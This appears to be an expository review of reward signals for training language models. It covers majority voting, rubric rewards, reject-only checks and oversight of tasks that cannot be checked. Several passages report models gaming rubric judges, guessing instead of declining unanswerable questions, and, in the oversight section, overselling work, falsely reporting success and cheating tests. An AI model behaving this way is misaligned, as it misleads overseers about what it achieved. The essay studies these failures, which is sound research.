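| Web questions | Reference answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
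| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with reference answers and training on chat with a reward model led to MATH-500 results only three problems apart out of 500, but AlpacaEval scores 31 points apart. The AlpacaEval gap depends on both the prompts and the reward. Switching to the reward model added only 4.4 points when the prompts were mathematics problems, but 12.7 points when they were the web questions, where responses can vary more in quality.

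Training on chat prompts improved mathematics scores, which is surprising because only 4.4 per cent of the prompts, about 220, concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model has learned to recognise correct reasoning to some extent. But 220 requests are hardly enough to teach a model competition mathematics, so most of the gain presumably came from ability that the base model already had but rarely used. The first 1,000 chat prompts alone raised the MATH-500 score to 76.4, which is consistent with this explanation.

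Mathematics training with reference answers raised the score on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended requests, from 4.3 to 29.9. Most of the gain came in the first five passes through the problems, which brought the score to 27.2. It was 29.7 after ten passes and 29.9 after fifteen. The chat-trained model kept improving over the same passes, from 42.4 to 45.1 to 61.2. More checkable questions would probably not have helped, because General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many questions with reference answers, scored 30.3.

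Part of the early gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. About a quarter of the base model's responses on Arena-Hard ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3 per cent after mathematics training, and a judge will prefer almost any finished answer to one that never stops. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, gained much less. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1. The Llama result is the better guide for models that already work as assistants, and it suggests that training only on checkable problems does little for open-ended work.

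Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs with an eight-billion-parameter model and found about the same gap, with AlpacaEval scores of 35.6 for mathematics and 63.6 for chat. All these models are far smaller than the best ones of late 2026.

The reliance on model judges is a bigger worry. No people rated the responses. One model supplied the reward and another judged the result, and both may give high scores to the same kinds of answers. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model still won, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The lead on Arena-Hard remained after a statistical correction for length and formatting, so longer answers do not fully explain it. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

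Experiments by Yin and colleagues do not settle whether later training on mathematics can undo what a model learned from chat. When they trained on chat first and mathematics second, the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. In the reverse order, the model reached 83.2 on MATH-500, the best of their four-billion-parameter runs, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval.

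### Does mathematics training help elsewhere?

Earlier work was less encouraging. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other subjects. The training method was the best predictor of whether gains carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better in other subjects than models trained to imitate solutions written by another model.

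Huan and colleagues then trained one 14-billion-parameter model both ways on the same mathematics problems. Each of the first three columns averages scores on four benchmarks, and the last shows how well the model follows simple instructions.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | 69.2 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
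| Reinforcement learning, answer key | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 70.0 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the average that appears here as 51.0, but its four scores add up to the lower figure.)

A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself, which changes it only slightly, while imitation pulls it towards someone else's writing. Huan and colleagues found much smaller changes in word probabilities after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Label-free training also uses the model's own text, so its results should be closer to the last row than the middle one.

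The "non-reasoning" benchmarks are narrower than the name suggests. They include reading questions and factual questions with fixed answers, and software can check most of the instructions in the last column. Scores in that column barely changed under reinforcement learning. Together with the experiments by Yin and colleagues, these results suggest that training on checkable mathematics rarely damages other abilities and often helps on tasks with a definite answer, but helps much less on tasks where one acceptable response can be better than another.

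### Questions that cannot be answered

Benchmark averages can hide the loss of a particular habit. The habit most clearly at risk is saying that a question has no answer. Suppose a training set contains a copy of the bagel problem with the starting amount missing: "Olivia buys five bagels at $3 each. How much money does she have left?" A good response asks how much she started with, or answers "$15 less than she had".

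Suppose that, of ten sampled solutions, five answer $15, two assume that she had $20 and answer $5, and three point out the missing amount. A vote that accepts only numbers rewards $15 and makes the three good responses less likely. If the software counted "cannot be answered" as an answer, that answer would still lose this vote by five to three, though it could win other votes.

Running a program might help here, because the obvious program subtracts 15 from a variable with no value, and Python stops with an error. But T3RL would then fall back on the vote, and a model writing the program may instead make up a starting amount.

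Answer keys contain fewer such questions, because whoever writes the key normally needs an answer for each one. They still create a similar pressure to guess on hard questions. If a model has a one-in-twenty chance of guessing right, a guess scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. *TIAR* (2026) describes the result as a good test-taker that prefers guessing to abstaining. In label-free training, nobody may have checked that the questions have answers, so I expect the pressure to be stronger there.

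*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 582 school problems, each with a necessary number removed. Models trained to reason at length typically wrote two to four times as much as they did on the intact problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens (words or parts of words) on the incomplete problems and 1,226 on the intact ones, yet it declined to answer or asked for the missing number on only 16.5 per cent of the incomplete problems. GPT-4o, which had no such training, wrote about 200 tokens on either kind and declined 46.9 per cent of the incomplete ones. When asked only for the value of *a*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

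This comparison does not show that reasoning training must have this effect. These models differ in many ways besides their training, and OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, declined 55.7 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4o.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 20 datasets of questions that they should sometimes decline to answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from, but both had learned to reason largely by imitation. To isolate the effect of verifiable rewards, Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that used verifiable rewards. This evidence comes from one family of models, and the language model that classified the responses was right 88 per cent of the time.

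Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) report the largest drop in refusals in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a standing instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model did not know. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the models refused between 0 and 8 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems, a drop of more than 80 per cent in some cases.

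*Ask, Condition or Abstain* reports a more mixed result. It scores responses to incomplete questions from 0 for silently inventing the missing fact, through 50 for a plain refusal, to 100 for asking for it. Answer-only training cut Qwen3-8B's average from 22.8 to 8.7. The researchers had first trained that model on examples from their missing-premise data, so part of the drop may be because it lost what it had just learned. Answer-only training raised the average of a Llama model without that preparation from 3.3 to 6.2.

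When the test prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, answer-only training did not reduce refusals. The refusal rate went from 72.6 to 74.1 per cent on one set of unanswerable questions, and from 45.8 to 52.1 per cent on another. When Song and colleagues gave their models the same option, refusals almost disappeared. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that their models had the option throughout training and were never rewarded for taking it, whereas *Ask, Condition or Abstain* seems to add it only for the test.

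### Practice, reward or style

A model might stop declining to answer because its training contained no incomplete questions, or because the reward penalized declining. Training might also have changed the model's style, so that it ends every response with a definite answer even when it has detected a problem. These explanations call for different remedies.

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that open training collections contain few questions with missing context, so models get little practice with them. Song and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of their training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals on those. For one seven-billion-parameter model, refusals rose from 1 to 81 per cent on unanswerable word problems and from 1 to 94 per cent on unanswerable factual questions, which the training did not include.

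This supports the practice explanation, but adding the questions also changed which responses were rewarded, so the experiment does not separate the effect of practice from the effect of the changed reward. Practice also works only if the model sometimes produces the right response. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model in the same study reached only 4 per cent, presumably because it almost never wrote "I don't know" and so could rarely be rewarded for it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for a similar failure on open-ended questions.

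The same paper has the cleanest test of this explanation, because it kept the questions fixed and changed only the reward for "I don't know". On multiple-choice medical questions, a two-billion-parameter model never declined when the penalty for declining was half a point, declined 7 per cent of the time when the penalty was a quarter of a point, and always declined when declining added 0.3 points to the reward. These questions had answers, though, so a model that declines them all is useless.

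The model s1.1 learned to reason by imitating written solutions, without any reward. Fan and colleagues found that it declined to answer 16 per cent of the incomplete school problems, against 44 per cent for its base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its average response was also longer, at 5,024 tokens against 219. A reward that penalises declining cannot explain the drop in refusals, but a lack of incomplete questions in the training data could.

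Models can recognise that a question lacks necessary information and still answer it, as with the impossible tasks discussed earlier. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined models' reasoning as well as their final answers. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recognised that information was missing in 52.9 per cent of incomplete questions but declined to answer only 21.1 per cent. Telling it to check first whether it had all the information raised the share it declined to 65.8 per cent, without any training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally tell whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

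Style seems to account for much of the loss in existing reasoning models, since a sentence in the prompt recovers so much of it. Label-free training could add the other two causes, depending on how it handles problems it cannot check. If it drops incomplete questions, the model gets no practice with them. If it falls back on the vote, it penalizes declining whenever the sampled solutions agree on an invented answer. These errors might not cancel out across questions in the way Wilson and colleagues describe, because answering anyway is the same mistake every time. Nobody appears to have tested this in a label-free run.

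### What the repairs cost

An obvious fix is to include incomplete questions in training and reward the model for declining to answer them. Gu and colleagues first tried this with a simple reward, which raised the share of incomplete questions that the Qwen3 model declined from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent, while accuracy on complete questions fell from 97.5 to 96.1 per cent.

They then trained the model to begin by stating whether the question is answerable and to stop there if it is not. This raised the first figure to 72.4 per cent, but accuracy on complete questions fell to 93.4 per cent, mostly because the model declined about one in twenty of them. The trade-off was steeper for a second model, which declined 88.5 per cent of incomplete questions, up from 18.6, while its accuracy on complete ones fell from 91.8 to 86.8 per cent.

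The simple version did not hurt performance on harder mathematics. On 450 Omni-MATH problems, the share that the Qwen3 model solved within eight attempts went from 86.4 to 86.9 per cent, a difference of two problems. Its responses became about a fifth shorter, with less of the back-and-forth that Gu and colleagues call ineffective hesitation.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* gives the largest reward for asking about the missing fact, a smaller one for an answer that leaves the fact as an unknown, and the smallest for a plain refusal. It penalizes invented facts. About 30 per cent of the training questions were incomplete. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including those from a simpler method that rewards only "I don't know" on incomplete questions.

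| Training | Incomplete questions (score) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7 | 75.2 | 37.1 |
| Correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 64.6 |
| Also rewards "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0 | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| Also rewards asking and conditional answers | 51.7 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 64.2 |

Performance on ordinary mathematics drops slightly, mainly on the easy school problems of GSM8K. A model that plainly refused every incomplete question would score 50, so 51.7 is a modest result for a method meant to teach something better than refusing. The training reward also used the same scale as the test, which favours the method.

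The mix of questions matters more than the choice between these two rewards. In shorter runs, raising the share of incomplete questions from 30 to 50 per cent lifted the score on them from 43.8 to 53.2, but cut accuracy on GSM8K from 90.1 to 82.1 per cent and on AIME from 60.8 to 52.6. Song and colleagues made only 10 per cent of their questions incomplete, and all four of their models still lost between 3 and 10 points on a set of 40 AMC problems, though scores on MATH-500 did not change for three of them.

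All these methods require knowing which questions are incomplete. That is a kind of label, but it may be easy to produce. If a model deletes a necessary fact from a complete problem, the right response to the altered version is to decline or ask, even if nobody knows the answer to the original. Label-free training could therefore use such questions without an answer key, provided the deletion does make them unanswerable. When Song and colleagues checked a sample of questions that o3-mini had altered, 87 per cent were properly unanswerable. Training on the rest would have rewarded unjustified refusals.

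Another risk is that a model that learns to stop whenever the text omits something might refuse to answer the planks problem, although any adult can supply the missing fact. The repaired models' extra refusals on complete questions may be a sign of this, but the tests do not separate missing facts that a reader can supply from those that nobody could.

Another approach uses the model's own confidence instead of marking its answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) taught six models to decline short factual questions when their confidence was low, and found no detectable difference from teaching them with correctness labels. The method missed confident wrong answers, which made up 36 per cent of all items, and trained the models on them, as majority voting can.

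## Reward signals for problems that no program can check

No program can confirm an estimate of how many piano tuners work in Chicago, and majority voting would reward the most common guess. Reward models trained on human preferences can score chat responses, and trained graders can score written proofs, but both require many human judgements. Several groups have tried rewards that mostly need fewer judgements. For each, it matters whether the reward measures correctness or a feature that happened to accompany correct answers on problems people could check.

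### Checks that can only reject

Two simple tests can show that some attempts at the piano tuner estimate are wrong.

| Attempt | Result | Do the units come out as tuners? | Fewer tuners than residents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Assumes 20% of households own a piano | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out the hours per tuning | 25 | No | Yes |
| Multiplies by a tuner's yearly working hours instead of dividing | 200,000,000 | No | No |

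The tests reject 25 and 200 million. They accept both 50 and 200, which cannot both be right.

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) use the term "one-sided verifiability" for cases where rejected solutions are almost always wrong, but a sizeable share of accepted ones are wrong too. They measured this on code, logic puzzles and mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, every program that failed a problem's public tests was wrong, but so were 21 per cent of those that passed on one benchmark and 65 per cent on another.

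Ordinary training treats acceptance as success. Suppose the tests reject two of ten piano solutions, and six of the other eight assume that 20 per cent of households own a piano. With a reward of 1 for passing, each accepted solution gets an advantage of +0.2, so the update reinforces the 20 per cent guess six times. Negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO) learns only from the rejections:

1. Each rejected solution adds a loss of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r is its current probability divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Lowering the loss makes the solution less likely, and the push fades as r falls.
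2. The algorithm multiplies these losses by the share of solutions that passed, here 0.8. If every solution failed, the weight is zero, because the model has produced nothing better to move towards.
3. Accepted solutions add no loss of their own. They gain probability only when rejected ones lose it.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a CodeContests programming problem at least once in a given number of attempts.

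| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO, reward for passing | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO widened the range of problems the model could solve but hardly improved its first attempt. This is a serious drawback for estimates, because someone with 512 estimates of the number of piano tuners has no way to pick out the right one, while a programmer with 512 candidate programs can run more tests.

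A solution that fails such a check is wrong, provided the condition holds for every right answer. The check can still miss many wrong solutions. Xu and colleagues also had the models look for errors in their own olympiad solutions. At least 95 per cent of the rejections were justified, but the models flagged only 9 to 13 per cent of the wrong solutions. A units test has a similar weakness if the model that writes the program also writes down the units.

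Reject-only checks work better for some problems than others. They can expose a bad step in a proof, as when setting x = 0 refutes the faulty factorisation of the cubic. But a test that Steve's new planks are no longer in total than his old ones would accept both eight and ten as answers. In the problem about points A, B and C, 8 and 2 are both possible lengths, so a check that rejects only impossible lengths would accept either.

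### Scoring a response against a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model judges whether a response meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the criteria for each question with a reference answer in front of it. It labels them Essential, Important, Optional or, for common mistakes, Pitfall. The usual reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An invented rubric for the ambulance station might be:

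| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States an objective and explains why it suits the council | 5 |
| Reports the average and the longest distance | 3 |
| Considers whether one village needs ambulances more often | 2 |

A plan that meets every criterion except the one about distances scores 0.7. Rubrics can also cover reasoning that an answer key doesn't check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious steps even when they lead to a correct answer.

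Other groups have tested the method from *Rubrics as Rewards* as a baseline. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar checklist to train a three-billion-parameter model that could not yet follow instructions. The model's average on five open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 28.3, about the same as with a conventional reward model (28.8). *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. A judge preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons. However, the win rate levelled off within a few hundred steps, while the training reward climbed almost to its maximum.

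Motwani and colleagues replaced separate scores for each story with pairwise comparisons. A frozen copy of the original model compares the eight stories written for a prompt, and each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The researchers also start the comparisons with one criterion, such as plot coherence, and add another every 100 steps, giving the newest half the weight. They chose that interval because, when they trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on it but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

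With both changes, the win rate rose to 73.9 per cent. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and chose the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed marking criteria, the method improved the score by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the fixed rubric. The researchers derived their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, which favours their method in this comparison. The method needs no reference answers or stronger model, but someone still has to write the criteria. The human ratings are better evidence than most in this field, but they measure how much people liked the stories, which have no correct answer.

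### How models exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and distinguished two ways a rubric reward can go wrong.

One problem is that the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common error was marking a criterion with several parts as met when the response met only some of them. In the ambulance rubric, a judge making this error would give all five points to a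 plan that states an objective without explaining the choice.

The other problem is that the rubric may leave out what matters, even when the judge is good. The panel of three models compared the original model's responses with those of the model after medical training with the more accurate judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without it. It rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

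Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the loss occurred because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. A plan for the ambulance station that gives the wrong longest distance can still earn credit for reporting one. No people judged these comparisons, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but it is hard to call the result an improvement in medical answers.

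Researchers have proposed several repairs. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty criteria before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria that a response must meet together, which makes it harder to earn points one criterion at a time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step. When Motwani and colleagues dropped criteria this way, the fiction win rate rose from 57.5 to 65.7 per cent.

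A rubric therefore measures correctness only as far as its criteria describe it and the judge can recognise it. In the problem about Steve's planks, a criterion such as "does not join offcuts" would catch the mistake, but only if the rubric's writer thought of offcuts.

Jiang and colleagues replace the judge with software. A model extracts keywords from reference responses, and the reward depends on how many of them a new response contains in the same order. Short Python checks add a score for length and format. The three-billion-parameter model averaged 31.1 with this reward, better than with the checklist or the reward model. But the software checks only words. If the keywords for the planks problem were "whole", "offcut" and "eight", a response would get full marks for content even if it said that each plank gives two whole metres and an offcut, and that joining the offcuts raises the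 total from eight to ten.

### Choosing between two answers

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns an open-ended task into a question with a definite answer. The model receives a request and two responses in random order, reasons about them and picks the better one. It earns a reward of 1 if its choice matches a recorded preference and 0 otherwise. The roughly 20,000 pairs came from existing preference datasets, so the method still relies on labels. A label-free version would have to take the preferences from a model, whose judgments could be wrong.

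A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way averaged 40.8 on seven open-ended benchmarks, compared with 32.7 before training and 37.5 after training with a reward model. The lead over reward-model training shrank to 1.75 points when both methods used prompts from the same source. For a model without reasoning training, the lead was half a point.

Choosing does not give the model practice in writing. When Zhang and colleagues trained on choices alone, the model's responses became very short. They fixed this by adding a small amount of ordinary reward-model training, so the reported gains come from the two kinds of training combined.

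Showing the model two options also gives it a hint. Seeing "eight planks" next to "ten planks" may lead it to consider the offcuts, but it gets no such hint when it has to produce an answer itself. Random guessing between the two options is also right half the time. The reward measures whether the model can recognise the preferred response, and the benchmark gains suggest that this ability partly carries over to writing. The gains do not show that the model becomes better at noticing a fact that nobody has pointed out.

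### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, ignore the answer altogether and reward the way a solution's reasoning is organised:

1. Split the reasoning into steps and convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Group similar steps. Each group, such as calculating or checking, becomes a point in a graph.
3. Draw a line between two points if a step from one group directly follows a step from the other.
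4. Calculate the reward C/2 + 1/(1 + L). C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how often a point's neighbours are also connected to each other. L is the average number of lines on the shortest route between two points.

Suppose a solution to the planks problem goes from reading the question to calculating to checking. The three points form a chain, with C = 0 and L = 4/3, and the reward is 0.43. If the solution then returns to the question, the points form a triangle, with C = 1 and L = 1, and the reward is 1. In both cases, the reward does not depend on whether the calculation gives eight or ten.

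The structure reward worked surprisingly well on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, raising its average on four benchmarks from 64.5 to 72.2 per cent, compared with 71.1 for a majority vote and 71.7 for an answer key. These were single runs, so the small differences between the three methods are weak evidence of which is best. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the structure reward raised the average from 18.7 to only 20.7 per cent, while the answer key raised it to 23.3.

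The similar results with Qwen3-4B may have a common cause. On AIME 2025, the untrained model's responses averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the 8,192-token limit in training. Training with the structure reward, the vote or the answer key shortened the responses and raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points. If the test had a similar limit, some of the gain may come from more responses finishing within it.

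A separate test suggests that good structure does accompany correct answers. The researchers sampled 256 responses to each AIME 2025 problem from the untrained model and picked the one with the highest structure reward. It was correct on 50 per cent of the problems, compared with 23 per cent for a random response. No selection method could have done better, because the model had produced a correct response to only half of the problems. After the model was trained to raise the structure reward, it produced a correct response to 80 per cent of the problems, but the same method picked a correct one on only 60 per cent.

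Answers to open-ended problems can't be compared with the truth in this way. On WildBench, a set of varied user requests, the model's score rose by 9.1 points when GPT-4o judged the answers but by only 1.8 when a newer Claude model judged them.

### Rewarding what another model would write

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) score a response by how probable its words are under a second model. In simplified form, the reward is the average natural logarithm of these probabilities. For example, the reward is −0.69 if the second model gives every word a probability of 0.5, and −2.30 if it gives every word a probability of 0.1.

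The experiments used small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Judges preferred each trained model to its starting version in 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of comparisons. As a control, the researchers replaced the second model with one whose parameters were random. The trained model still won 55.8 per cent of comparisons, so some of the gain did not depend on a sensible score. With every non-random second model, it won at least 59.2 per cent.

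Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct. In one of their examples, the trained model was asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name. It answered "No" and then gave the new name, Meta Platforms. The answer is fluent but contradicts itself. Using a second model helps when the two make different mistakes. If both tend to make the mistake of joining Steve's offcuts, a solution that reaches ten this way will still score as unsurprising.

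### Checking only when the vote is close

A model can also check its own answers. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* uses such checks, but they can overrule the vote only when few solutions agree. Before designing the method, the researchers had found that self-checking improved the pseudo-labels by up to about five points when agreement was low, and by almost nothing otherwise.

| Agreement among solutions | Source of the pseudo-label | Other training |
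|---|---|---|
| High | Majority vote | The model learns to check, with the majority answer as the standard. Solutions of unusual length earn a small bonus to preserve variety |
| Medium | Majority vote | None |
| Low | The most popular answer that passes more than half of its checks | The model learns to check against that answer. If no answer passes, the question has no effect |

Qwen3-4B averaged 42.5 per cent on six benchmarks with this method, compared with 32.7 per cent with the plain vote and 45.6 per cent with an answer key. This large gain over voting came on problems with definite answers, where re-checking can expose a mistake.

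If the model confidently misreads a question, however, and nine of ten solutions say that Steve gets ten planks, the question falls into the high-agreement group. The method then rewards those nine and also trains the model to accept ten when it checks answers. The reward measures the model's confidence, which matches correctness only on problems the model usually reads correctly.

### What each reward can reach

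Most of these experiments used mathematics, code, puzzles, fiction, health questions or chat, so the third column of the table is inferred from what each reward requires rather than from test results.

| Reward | Needs | Problem types within reach | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject-only check | A condition that every right answer meets | Estimates and steps in proofs; seldom separates two readings of a text or figure | Accepts plausible wrong answers |
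| Rubric | Written criteria and a capable judge, often a reference answer | All four, if the judge can read figures | Credit for missing content; no penalty for unlisted errors |
| Keywords | Reference responses | Explanations of word problems, proofs and modelling choices | The right words in a wrong argument |
| Multiple choice | Pairs with a known better response | All four | No practice in producing answers; very short responses |
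| Reasoning structure | Long written reasoning | All four, because it ignores the content | The same reward for right and wrong answers |
| Second model's probabilities | Another capable model | All four, if that model can read figures | Rewards familiar wording and shared mistakes |
| Self-checking when agreement is low | Final answers that software can compare | Word problems, figures and some estimates, but not written proofs | Reinforces confident mistakes |

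Wide applicability is a weak reason to choose a reward signal. The structure reward applies to almost any problem because it doesn't depend on whether the solution is right. A units test applies to few problems, but its rejections are trustworthy.

Combining rewards might offset some of these weaknesses. Xu and colleagues suggest that comparing accepted solutions could supply the positive signal that NOPO lacks. In the piano tuner example, tests of units and magnitude would first remove 25 and 200 million, and a model would then compare the solutions that give 50 and 200. The comparison would depend on whether 5 or 20 per cent of households own a piano, a narrower question than the original and one that someone could look up.

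## What this means for overseeing harder tasks

Running Python code is not enough to check how many planks Steve gets or how many piano tuners work in Chicago. Anyone who has used a saw can see that the answer to the first problem is eight planks, not ten, but hardly anyone can tell whether 50 tuners is a good estimate. Asking a person would therefore fix the reward for the plank problem but not for the tuner problem.

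In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute place tasks on two separate scales. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if nobody can say exactly what makes an answer good and reasonable experts may disagree.

The other scale is how well people judge the results. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can write down precise criteria for what a bus looks like, but people do it reliably. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, so polling more of them would not have corrected the mistake.

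| Problem | Crisp or fuzzy? | Can people judge an answer? | What can a program check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve's planks | Crisp | Easily | The arithmetic |
| Order of points in a figure | Fuzzy, like the bus | At a glance | The calculation that follows |
| Written proof | Mostly crisp | Experts can, if it is short enough | A formal version, which may differ from the text |
| Number of piano tuners | Crisp, but nobody has counted | Poorly | The arithmetic and the units |
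| Site of the ambulance station | Fuzzy | Partly, since the council knows its own priorities | Whether the site is best for a given objective |

A problem's place in the table can change as its solutions get longer. A mathematician can judge a one-page proof, but not one of more than 250,000 pages, the length reached by written versions of Alpöge's Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What an overseer measures

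Suppose a program can check 60 per cent of a model's tasks. The model gets 95 per cent of those right and 70 per cent of the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70, or 85 per cent, but an overseer who sees only the results of the checks will report 95 per cent.

From the checks alone, the overseer can conclude only that overall accuracy is between 57 and 97 per cent, because the model could be getting all of the uncheckable tasks wrong or all of them right. More training could also move reported accuracy and overall accuracy in opposite directions. If accuracy rose to 98 per cent on the checkable tasks and fell to 60 per cent on the others, reported accuracy would rise by three points while overall accuracy fell to about 83 per cent.

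A small audit solves most of this problem when people can judge the answers. Grading 100 randomly chosen unchecked answers would typically put the estimate for that group within about 5 percentage points of the true value, and the overall estimate within about 2. But if the graders mistakenly accept half of the wrong answers, they would measure 85 per cent on the unchecked tasks, and the overseer would report 91 per cent overall. Grading 10,000 answers would reduce the margin of error but still give 91 per cent.

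The 95 per cent may also overstate what the model can do. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to hard science problems that reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. For example, a model can find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, so checking the steps for errors doesn't expose the shortcut. AI judges can recognise such shortcuts, but they miss them on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

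Models seem to behave worse on difficult tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on harder and larger tasks. This is one researcher's experience, but developers' own tests found similar behaviour. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent.

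### Relying on generalisation

The limits of automatic checking would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks reliably carried over to other tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that they largely will. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared reinforcement learning with the earlier history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

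He said models already generalise substantially from tasks with verifiable results to tasks without them. He still had a little doubt about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel.

Amodei gave no measurements, but researchers have studied a related question, which is whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, split four sets of questions by measures such as school grade. They then compared models that had learned from easy questions with models that had learned from hard ones:

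share of the gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

If an untrained model scored 50 per cent on a test of hard questions, and training on easy questions raised that to 58 per cent while training on hard ones raised it to 60, the easy questions would have produced 80 per cent of the gain from hard questions. In the experiments, the share was usually between 70 and 100 per cent. Easy questions could even be the better choice, because people label them more cheaply and with fewer mistakes.

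Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the answers of thousands of models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, divided each benchmark into ten levels and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap between training and test difficulty grew. Accuracy sometimes fell below what the model had achieved before this training.

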